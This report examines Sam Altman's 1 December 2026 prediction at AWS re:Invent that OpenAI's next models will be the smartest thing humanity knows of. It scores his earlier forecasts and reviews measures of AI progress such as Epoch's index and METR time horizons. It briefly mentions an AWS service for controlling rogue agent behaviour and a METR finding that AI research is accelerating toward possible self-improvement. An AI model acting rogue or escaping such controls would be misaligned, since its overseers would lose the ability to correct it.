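# Sam Altman's December 2026 claims about AI progress and OpenAI's next models

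## What Altman said on 1 December 2026

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, a chatbot released on 30 November 2022. According to his speaker biography in Webex's *Frontier Models & AI*, he was president of Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, from 2014 to 2019, and co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab in 2015. He has made public forecasts about AI ever since, and they get attention partly because he sees OpenAI's models before the public does.

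On Tuesday 1 December 2026, Altman joined Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), on stage in Las Vegas at re:Invent, the annual conference of Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS's programme lists Altman among several guests in Garman's morning keynote, along with the head of the delivery company DoorDash and an executive from the insurer Allianz. Garman asked what would change in technology in 2027. Altman, speaking four years and a day after ChatGPT's release, answered that the pace of change had been astonishing and would keep accelerating through 2027. He predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. He also said that people's current work with AI felt like a "new renaissance".

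### What OpenAI makes

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained to predict which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next in a passage. The model can write at any length by repeating this prediction. A model that predicts well enough can also answer questions, write code and use software.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next piece of text in a vast collection, and after every batch of predictions the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right predictions more likely. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. When asked a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

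In post-training, developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions, reason and complete tasks. They train it on examples of good answers, or have people or programs score its attempts and then adjust it to produce more answers like those that scored well.

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. The models can try an approach, detect an error and start again, which helps a lot in mathematics and programming but takes more computing time per answer.

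An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. A programming agent, for example, reads a project's files, changes code, runs the tests, looks at what failed and tries again. OpenAI's programming agent is Codex.

OpenAI has numbered its main models since the first GPT in 2018. ChatGPT first ran on a version of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, then o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in September 2024, and GPT-5 in August 2025. The current models in April 2026 were GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and by August OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6, which came in versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that the company announced it as the start of the "AGI era" and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap". AGI, or artificial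 general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. By December the strongest OpenAI model on sale was GPT-6.2 Astra.

So the "next class" is whatever comes after GPT-6.2 Astra. An improvement like that can come from a larger or better pretraining run, new post-training methods, or both. In the published accounts of his answer, Altman did not say which he meant.

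### The wording of the answer

Those accounts differ, and the differences matter for one of the claims. *AWS, OpenAI team up on cyber security* (Mzekandaba, 2026), written for the South African site ITWeb, is the longest English version, but it contains some evident mishearings. It quotes Altman as saying "launching our own classic models", which he is very unlikely to have said. *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency PTI published by Deccan Chronicle, has "next class of models", which sounds similar and makes sense. Mzekandaba also has AI solving "the hardest promising apps", which was probably "the hardest problems in maths" (a guess, but it fits the year). *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼* (凤凰网, 2026), from the Chinese portal Ifeng, translates the answer and includes passages that Mzekandaba left out. Any English taken from it is a translation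 of a translation, so its exact words deserve little weight.

Altman's wording on the pace of progress is well attested. *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (Moore, 2026) quotes its title phrase directly from him, and Mzekandaba has almost the same quotation. Altman also asked the audience to consider how much progress "accelerated this year", then to imagine it "accelerating again next year", and said that by the end of 2027 "what we expect AI to do will be totally changed". That forecast requires progress to be faster in 2027 than in 2026.

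Altman's own evidence was a comparison with the start of 2026. He said some people were using models in some ways then, but "it was not mainstream" and they were not creating entire applications with them. This is clearly wrong about chatbots, since ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of weekly users in 2025. It is much more accurate about agents that write whole programs, and the audience of AWS customers may well have understood it that way. He added that very few people had expected AI to be discovering new knowledge by then.

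The wording matters most in the prediction about the next models. Mzekandaba prints it as "the smartest thing [AI] we'll know", where the bracketed word is an editorial insertion. With that word, the claim is modest, because OpenAI's next flagship would only have to beat the other AI systems around at the time, which new flagships often do, at least for a few weeks. Without it, the claim is far larger, because the things we know of include people, so the model would have to be smarter than any human who has ever lived.

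PTI's paraphrase, "smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe", supports the larger reading. The Chinese translation also mentions the universe, in a direct quotation saying roughly that the model will be the most intelligent being in it. Mzekandaba's sentence is garbled, so a missing phrase would not be surprising, and Altman very probably did say something about the universe. PTI's qualifier "humanity knows of", which the Chinese version lacks, is worth keeping because without it Altman would be ranking OpenAI's product against any minds that might exist around other stars, and nobody has evidence about those.

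Altman made this prediction without hedging. Mzekandaba quotes him as saying "this is going to be", and the Chinese quotation uses "will", although the Chinese headline has "may". He was less dramatic about what the models would do with their intelligence, saying they would "help us push the frontiers" of engineering, of building things and of science. In this answer, at least, he was describing help for researchers and did not claim that the models would do science alone.

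The Chinese translation is the main source for the claim about society. In it, Altman said OpenAI was already seeing startups finish, in a very short time, work that would have taken years not long ago. He said it felt like a new renaissance, with people from different fields quickly joining up, working across regions and finding new ways to create value. He named no startup and gave no figures. PTI and Moore both give the phrase "new renaissance" in English, so that wording does not depend on the translation. An earlier TechRadar article, *ChatGPT just leveled up*, had already discussed why Altman likened AI to the Renaissance rather than to a revolution, and its writer thought it "still too early to call it".

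Altman closed by predicting that in 2027, in Mzekandaba's wording, people will realise that someone who has a good idea and learns to work with AI "will build, create and discover things that are totally astonishing". In this forecast, the benefit goes to those who learn to use the tools. That is a sensible claim, but also a convenient one to make at a conference for people who buy them.

### What he left out

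None of these accounts has a name for the next models, a release date or a test. Altman said only that OpenAI was working towards launching them. He was answering a question about 2027, so a launch in that year is the natural reading, but he did not commit to one. (He did promise a model called GPT-6.2 Cyber "soon". That is a specialised version of the current generation, so its arrival will not settle anything about the next one.)

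The lack of a test for "smartest" is the bigger gap. The word could mean the best score on a set of exams, the most important discovery, the widest range of skills or the fewest stupid mistakes, and a model can be far ahead of people on one of these and behind them on another. Without an agreed measure, admirers and critics of the next model will each be able to cite the results that suit them.

The published answer does not mention risks from the models either. The danger discussed that morning was hacking. According to Mzekandaba, Garman told the audience that the industry had logged 18,000 new software vulnerabilities in all of 2020 and now saw about that many every month, and that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a working attack had shrunk from months to two minutes. In a separate product launch, Amazon introduced AWS Greenlight, which its *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief*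 (2026) lists as a new service for controlling "rogue or unpredictable behavior by agents".

Altman also had worries. The day before, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual task.

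### The business between OpenAI and Amazon

Altman was at re:Invent as a supplier. The arrangement was only seven months old, because until April 2026 developers had to go through Microsoft's cloud, Azure, to use most of OpenAI's services. Microsoft and OpenAI announced a revised agreement on Monday 27 April. The next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026), Garman said at an event in San Francisco that AWS customers could try GPT-5.4 immediately and would get GPT-5.5 soon. The business newsletter Stratechery had interviewed Altman and Garman about their joint product the Friday before the Microsoft announcement. Its writer heard on Sunday night that Microsoft had news coming and wondered whether it would be a lawsuit.

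Companies use Amazon Bedrock, part of AWS, to rent AI models from several makers. OpenAI's products first appeared there as limited previews of its models, Codex and Bedrock Managed Agents, a service for running agents (OpenAI, 2026). On 11 August, Amazon added two of OpenAI's cybersecurity offerings for eligible customers. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) is dated 8 September, five days after OpenAI released the model. At re:Invent, Altman said the goal was now to release the cyber models on OpenAI's own platform and on Bedrock on the same day.

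Amazon has also invested in OpenAI. When it announced the partnership, Amazon said its teams would be able to customize OpenAI's models for customer-facing products, alongside its in-house Nova models. Amazon therefore stands to gain from OpenAI's success in at least two ways, through customers' spending on Bedrock and through the value of its stake. But it does not rely only on OpenAI. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) reported that AWS used the same conference to launch its own open-weight model, Ergo, which customers can download and run themselves. Ergo is built for long agent tasks and software engineering.

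The joint announcements of 1 December were mostly about security. OpenAI (2026) put GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for cybersecurity, on Bedrock for eligible customers and offered joint engineering support. According to Ifeng, this means engineers from both companies working inside a customer's own systems. Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026) gives the details. Customers get GPT-6 Cyber through a programme called Daybreak Red, and the more general GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna through Daybreak Blue, to look for exploitable flaws in their own applications. The bank JPMorgan Chase is using the cyber models for practice attacks on its own systems. OpenAI is also paying for up to $25 million in AWS credits, enough to give $50,000 each to 500 companies in essential services. The credits expire on 31 March 2027.

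OpenAI also said that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's, in less than six months there. That period presumably doesn't start with the April preview. When asked on stage about demand, Altman said "we didn't anticipate it was going to be this much".

A seller in this position has good reasons to forecast rapid improvement. A company choosing a supplier wants to know who will be ahead next year as well as who is ahead now. If it expects much better models by the end of 2027, it has a reason to train its staff, connect its data and sign contracts today. The same expectation helps OpenAI with investors and helps Amazon justify its stake.

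None of that makes the forecast false. Altman would have had reason to say something like this whether the next models were extraordinary or merely good, so his statement is weak evidence either way. He can see results from unreleased models that outsiders can't, but he presented none at re:Invent, so the forecast has to be judged on other evidence.

Superlatives are also routine in AI marketing. AWS had already advertised GPT-5.6 as "the smartest family of models from OpenAI yet", in a notice that HKU SPACE, the University of Hong Kong's continuing-education school, reposted as *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna are now generally available*. That claim is safe, because a company rarely launches a flagship worse than its last. Altman's prediction, if PTI reported it correctly, is much riskier, because it also compares the next models with people.

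## Altman's forecasts from 2015 to mid-2026 and how they turned out

Altman's December prediction can be compared with more than a decade of his earlier forecasts, most of them in six essays. He published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his own blog in 2015, *Moore's Law for Everything* in March 2021, and *Planning for AGI and Beyond* on OpenAI's website in February 2023. *The Intelligence Age* followed in September 2024, *Reflections* in January 2025 and *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025.

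Altman rarely attached a test to a forecast, so the third column of the table supplies a reasonable one.

| Essay | Forecast | What would count as its coming true | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine intelligence, part 1* | Machines smarter than people could be "ten or one hundred years away" | Their arrival between 2025 and 2115 | Open, with a range too wide to be much use |
| *Moore's Law for Everything* | Within five years, programs will "read legal documents and give medical advice" | Ordinary people and firms using software for both by March 2026 | Came true early |
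| *Moore's Law for Everything* | Within ten years, they will do "assembly-line work" and maybe become companions | Adaptable robots on assembly lines by March 2031 | Open for assembly lines; companion chatbots already exist |
| *Moore's Law for Everything* | In the decades after that, they will make new scientific discoveries | Discoveries by AI from the 2030s onwards | Happened sooner, so the forecast was too slow |
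| *Planning for AGI and Beyond* | Powerful AI will make progress in the world "much faster" | A visible speed-up in science or the economy | Visible in mathematics; no large effect on GDP |
| *The Intelligence Age* | Superintelligence is possible "in a few thousand days" | Its arrival between March 2030 and December 2032 | Open |
| *Reflections* | In 2025 the first agents may "join the workforce" and change companies' output | A measurable change in what firms produce by the end of 2025 | Missed, though probably by months rather than years |
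| *The Gentle Singularity* | 2025 has brought agents that do "real cognitive work" | Agents completing work that people would otherwise be paid for | True of programming, weak elsewhere |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | 2026 will likely bring systems that "can figure out novel insights" | New results that specialists care about | Came true |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | 2027 may bring robots that "can do tasks in the real world" | One robot doing varied jobs outside demonstrations | Open until the end of 2027 |

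### The essays of 2015 to 2023

The 2015 essay is mainly a warning. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and said it was extremely hard to predict when it would arrive. He thought progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", or might be so gradual that people barely noticed, two cases that cover most of the ways it could go.

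His guess about how it would happen was more informative. He admitted that the field had made little progress on learning and creativity in 40 years, but thought both might emerge from a few algorithms running on a lot of computing power. Language models fit that guess well, because they get most of their abilities from predicting text on an enormous scale.

The five-year forecast of 2021 ran out in March 2026. By then people had been pasting contracts and test results into ChatGPT for more than three years, so Altman was right, at least if nobody insists on settling whether the programs "think". (He made no promise about the quality of the advice.)

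But he got the order of events wrong. In 2021 he expected machines to do assembly-line work first and make scientific discoveries in later decades, but the discoveries came first. He noticed the problem quite early. When he introduced the image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, he recalled that people used to expect AI to take over physical labour, then office work, then perhaps creative work. "It now looks like it's going to go in the opposite order," he wrote. One of the largest errors in his record is therefore a forecast that was too cautious, so he does not always exaggerate.

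The 2021 essay also forecast, in a passage the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, that software would shift power from labour to capital, and that most people would end up worse off unless public policy adapted. Altman proposed taxing companies and land. Five years later he sounded less sure of this remedy. Fortune (2026) quoted him in March as saying of the same problem, "I don't think anyone knows what to do".

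*Planning for AGI and Beyond* gave no dates, and Altman allowed that progress "could hit a wall". He mainly argued, in a passage excerpted by the blogger Daniel Christian, that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI" was better than a sudden one because people and institutions would have time to adapt. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared this to an oil company that carries on as usual while planning to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite later date. Alexander worried that such a company would wait for a final proof of crisis that never arrives. His objection was about safety, but Altman's forecasts are similarly vague. Altman's post defines AGI only as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is loose enough that a company could say it has already built AGI or is still working toward it.

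### "A few thousand days"

Altman made his most famous forecast on 23 September 2024, in a sentence that begins "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". Journalists picked it up, including Morris (2024) in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*.

If "a few thousand days" means 2,000, the forecast runs to 16 March 2030. If it means 3,000, the forecast runs to 10 December 2032. A looser reading of 5,000 days would extend it to June 2038. The forecast was still unresolved when Altman spoke in Las Vegas on 1 December 2026, 799 days after he made it and about 40% of the way through the shortest of these periods.

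Altman's forecast about superintelligence by 2033 will be hard to score even then, because he wrote only that it was "possible" by that date and might take longer. A few months later he made a more definite forecast, telling Bloomberg in an interview quoted by VentureBeat (2025) that AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term". Donald Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and "probably" at least means more likely than not.

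Unfortunately that forecast has a deadline and no finish line. In February 2025, in a post called *Three Observations*, Altman himself described AGI as "a weakly defined term", and later that year, as Glenn Lockwood records, he called it "not a super-useful term". (The goal he announced in October 2025, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is much easier to check.)

### Agents in 2025

The clearest missed forecast is in *Reflections*, where Altman wrote that OpenAI now knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", and that in 2025 the first agents might join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies". Teasers from OpenAI employees then helped spread rumours online that the company had already built AGI. By 20 January, Fortune (2025) was reporting that Altman had told fans to lower their expectations.

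A year later, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport treated the failure as settled and asked why it had happened. He recalled that OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, had promised a ChatGPT that would do things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous scoring site, also marks Altman's forecast as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

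80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, offers a good explanation. Developers train reasoning models on problems where a program can check the answer, such as calculations or code that has to pass tests. Earlier training in following instructions had carried over to everyday tasks, and many people hoped these skills would too, but they mostly didn't. During 2025 the models got a lot better at mathematics, logic and programming but could not book a flight or organise a successful event on their own. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether an event was organised well.

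Altman did say "may", but his own later account supports the critics. In March 2026 he told an audience that AI had crossed into "major economic utility" over the previous few months, according to Fortune, which implies that it had not done so for most of 2025. He also said that agents would very soon be trusted with tasks lasting days or weeks.

*The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, treats agents more carefully. Its sentence about agents in 2025 describes something Altman thought had already happened. He singled out computer code, where the claim was strongest.

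### GPT-5 and what came after it

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of speculation about GPT-4's successor. At the launch Altman said that using GPT-5 was like talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject, whereas GPT-4 had been like talking to a college student.

GPT-5's first few days went badly. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and many users complained that they missed the older model's warmer manner. The company soon restored it for paying customers. The software that decides when a question needs the slower reasoning version also broke on the first day, and Altman admitted that this made GPT-5 seem far dumber than it was. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, called the model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming.

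Some people took the disappointment as a sign that AI progress in general was running out. Two well-known sceptics, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), warned against this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, telling readers that if GPT-5 had moved them towards the pair's views, they had possibly misunderstood those views. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society slowly, as earlier technologies did, and a bad product launch is not evidence for that.

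AI models continued to improve after that. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems whose answers a computer can check, OpenAI's o3 had scored 24% around the start of 2025. The research group Epoch AI reported a best score of 40.7% at the end of the year. In July 2026, Altman said he now found it difficult to name things GPT-5.6 could not do.

Altman had promised an expert in everything, but many customers liked the new model less than the one it replaced, so the critics were right about the launch. Any who thought it showed where the technology was heading were mistaken.

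### Insights in 2026, robots in 2027

When *The Gentle Singularity* came out, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman's year-by-year forecast was bold, but he had reservations about the word "may" and about what the other terms meant. Those reservations were reasonable, since a "novel insight" could be almost anything, however trivial.

The definition hardly matters for 2026. Altman had said "likely", and his forecast came true with months to spare. By October, AI systems had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, and in September one seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, as Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Formal validation of the September result could take several years, but the forecast doesn't depend on it.

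The robot forecast has another year to run. Taken literally, it was already true when he wrote it, because factory robots have done tasks in the real world for decades, so he must have meant machines that can handle many different jobs. In an interview released on 28 July 2026, translated into Chinese by 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he expected robots to have their equivalent of ChatGPT's launch in two to three years, between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Ordinary people would type an instruction and watch a robot carry it out. That is more demanding than what the essay forecast, so he hasn't strictly contradicted himself, but 2027 is probably too early to plan on.

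### "Very near", but slower to matter

In the same interview Altman said AGI was very close. He thought OpenAI's 2019 staff would have called the 2026 models AGI, but he named two remaining gaps: models could not keep learning while in use, and they could not do complex physical tasks on their own. Outsiders can use these gaps to check the forecast. The second gap also makes the forecast harder to meet, because closing it depends on robots.

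Two days earlier, another interviewer published a conversation in which Altman said that humanity was now in the singularity, according to the Chinese version by 茄子 (2026), *奥尔特曼最新访谈*. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who helped popularise the word in a 2005 book, predicts human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). Altman used the word more loosely. He described a long exponential curve with no single moment of ignition, much as he had in the 2025 essay, where he announced that "the takeoff has started".

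In that conversation he also described a company about two weeks old that had rebuilt a whole suite of office software for AI agents to use. He thought this would have taken a startup a year not long before. The story resembles his remarks in Las Vegas about startups, but he could not remember the company's name.

A month later, Altman said he had misjudged how quickly AI would change the software industry. He told the podcaster David Senra in an interview of 23 August, translated in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), that when GPT-4 appeared in 2023 he had expected it to upend the industry quickly. He said people had instead kept buying from the same companies and wanted tools to work in familiar ways. He was partly glad, because a slower transition would be smoother.

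Altman's best example was himself. Although he has Codex, he still clicks through his email, copies text between chat programs and works down a to-do list, roughly as he has for twenty years. It is therefore not very surprising that an insurance company hasn't changed how it handles claims. He compared AI products to the smartphones that came before the iPhone, which had most of the technology but not the right design.

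Altman said he made this mistake in 2023, but he made it again in January 2025 with his forecast about the workforce. A month later, he was much more accurate in *Three Observations*, where he wrote that people would mostly spend 2025 as they had spent 2024 and that the world never changes all at once.

### The charge of hype

One of several complaints about Altman concerns money. TechSpot pointed out that his "a few thousand days" forecast appeared while OpenAI was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion.

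Maxwell Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year*, objected to a habit of having it both ways. For Zeff, *The Gentle Singularity* was a classic case of "hyping up the promise of AGI" while "simultaneously downplaying its arrival". The essay does do this. Altman wrote that ChatGPT was "in some big sense" already "more powerful than any human who has ever lived", and a few paragraphs later that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. (The first claim rests on ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, so it concerns reach more than intelligence. It is still a clear ancestor of the December superlative.)

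Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) is the harshest assessment. It describes many of Altman's statements as more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to think about the future, and says even the sincere ones often read like "a teenager's first sci-fi novel". It objects that *The Gentle Singularity* makes AI "all upside". That is a little unfair, since Altman did mention whole classes of jobs going away and unsolved safety problems, but he spent far fewer words on them than on the benefits.

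OpenAI's spending also offers some evidence of how much Altman trusted his own forecasts. In the July interview, translated by 龙, he said the company worried in early 2025 that revenue would not keep up with the computing power it was buying, so it spread its efforts across consumer apps and media as a hedge. Around the same time, he was telling the public that agents might soon change the output of companies. A critic could say he did not believe that forecast. A kinder reading is that he believed it but hedged because it was uncertain, as a sensible chief executive would. Revenue then grew so steeply that he now calls the worry absurd.

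### Todd's scoring

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of AI forecasts from several groups with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. If Altman and his peers were hyping AI, their forecasts should have been much too optimistic.

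| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
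| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solving a major open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the first two rows were higher than most people's but still far too low. He had given a 7% chance of such a breakthrough in mathematics by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

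Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb, that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18. Altman's record in 2025 fits this fairly well. He expected agents to change companies within the year, and by his own account they began to do so a few months late. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a similar case in mathematics, a forecaster who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. This had not happened by the end of the year, but AI seems to have solved one nine months later.

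Not all forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the survey that Epoch AI examined, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. The survey's only large error was on a cybersecurity test, where AI scored 82% against a forecast of 62%. For 2025, Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the hard tasks on a list he had agreed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

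So the scoring is good evidence against a simple version of the hype charge, that AI executives promise things that don't arrive. It is weaker evidence about Altman in particular, because "company leaders" is a broad group, and an average could make some members look better than their own records and others look worse. For example, AI Forecast Ledger records Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which was far worse than anything Altman predicted for that year.

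Eighteen months is long enough to test Altman's forecasts about agents and mathematics, but his biggest claims, about superintelligence and AGI, are for dates between 2029 and the early 2030s. A good record on short-term forecasts is some reason to take the long-term ones seriously. But if the short-term forecasts come true a few months late, that doesn't show whether the long-term ones will be a few years or a few decades late.

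Todd also had a stake in the answer. In March 2025 he had argued that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and many readers accused him of buying into executives' hype, so a finding that the executives were nearly right also vindicates him. He reports his own misses in detail, though, and the benchmark scores and revenue don't depend on his opinion. The complaints of Zeff and Ars Technica mostly still apply even if Altman's timing was right, because they concern how he sells the future and what he leaves out.

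## How fast AI models improved from 2022 to November 2026

Altman told the audience in Las Vegas that AI progress had accelerated in 2026 and would accelerate again in 2027. There is no agreed unit of machine intelligence, so researchers check claims like this with rough measures. The most useful are a combined score on many tests, the length of the tasks a model can finish, and how well it predicts text it has never seen. Combined scores and task lengths began rising faster in 2024 and have risen fairly steadily since. OpenAI's models hardly improved at predicting unseen text for almost three years, then improved very fast in 2026.

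### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single test covers the whole period. The exams that were difficult for GPT-4 in 2023 are now too easy to distinguish good models from each other, and GPT-4 would have scored close to zero on the hardest tests of 2026.

Epoch AI gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests in one statistical model. The model has one number for each AI system's ability, one for each test's difficulty, and one for how steeply scores on that test rise with ability. It predicts a score near zero when a test is far too hard for the system, about 50% when ability matches difficulty, and near 100% when the test is far too easy. A program then searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the real scores at once. Two systems that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as results from other systems and tests connect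 them.

The units are arbitrary, a bit like degrees of temperature. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. Readers can compare rates of progress on this scale, but a model at 160 isn't "7% smarter" than one at 150.

| Model | Release | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
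| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

The best score rose by less than three points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then by almost 14 in the next seven months, up to the full version of o1. Epoch AI's straight-line fits show that the leading models that answer without written reasoning gained about 6 points a year, while the leading reasoning models have gained about 14 a year since September 2024. Ivanov (2026) cites a newer Epoch estimate of 16.6 points a year in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*.

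The index provides little support for Altman's claims about 2026. Between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 the following June, the best score rose by 7.4 points, or about 15 a year, which is roughly the pace of 2025. However, Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Three points either way equals more than two months of progress, so a modest speed-up over half a year could easily go undetected. The figures also predate GPT-6 Astra.

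The blogger nostalgebraist split the scores by company in late 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, and found that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models, which then pulled ahead of everyone else's. Anthropic's models did not speed up similarly until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. A rough calculation from Epoch's table gives a similar result. Anthropic's best models gained about 14 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), then about 23 a year up to Claude Fable 5.

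METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found the same change when it assessed research inside Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase in speed.

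nostalgebraist has a duller explanation, that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training about a year after OpenAI did. Nobody credited AI research assistants with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the assistants weren't good enough yet. And if they caused the one in 2025, it is odd that the leading scores across the industry didn't speed up a second time. This is a good argument as far as the index goes. But the data that OpenAI published in November suggest that something did change there in 2026, in a part of training that the index picks up only indirectly.

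### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. To calculate it, METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. A model nearly always succeeds at tasks that take a person two minutes and nearly always fails at tasks that take a month, and the researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the results in between. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

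Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means it had about even odds of completing the kind of task METR uses, if the task would take a person that long. The model itself may take a few minutes, and it could not do everything a person can do in nearly five hours. People often misread such numbers, and *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, is an interview with one of the method's inventors about what they mean.

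METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for the faster trend. A later update gave much better support for a speedup. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon of the newer models doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. By November 2026, the usual figure for the doubling time was four months.

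Three more doublings after Claude Opus 4.5 would put the 50% horizon of the best models of November 2026 at about 39 hours, a full working week. (That is only arithmetic on the trend. METR did not measure it.)

A steady doubling time also makes Altman's claim ambiguous. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows from about 36 minutes to five hours in one year and to 39 hours in the next. Progress is then accelerating when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings, and Altman didn't explain which he meant. If he meant hours, his forecast for 2027 only requires the trend to continue.

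Long horizons are difficult to measure. To place a model at 40 hours, METR needs many tasks that take people much longer than 40 hours, and someone has to spend weeks doing each one. The full title of METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

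An amateur reanalysis suggests that the pace of improvement is much better established than the claim that a model can do "five hours" of work. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact, even when few people tried it, and uses estimates where nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added this uncertainty to the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

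ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If METR did, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

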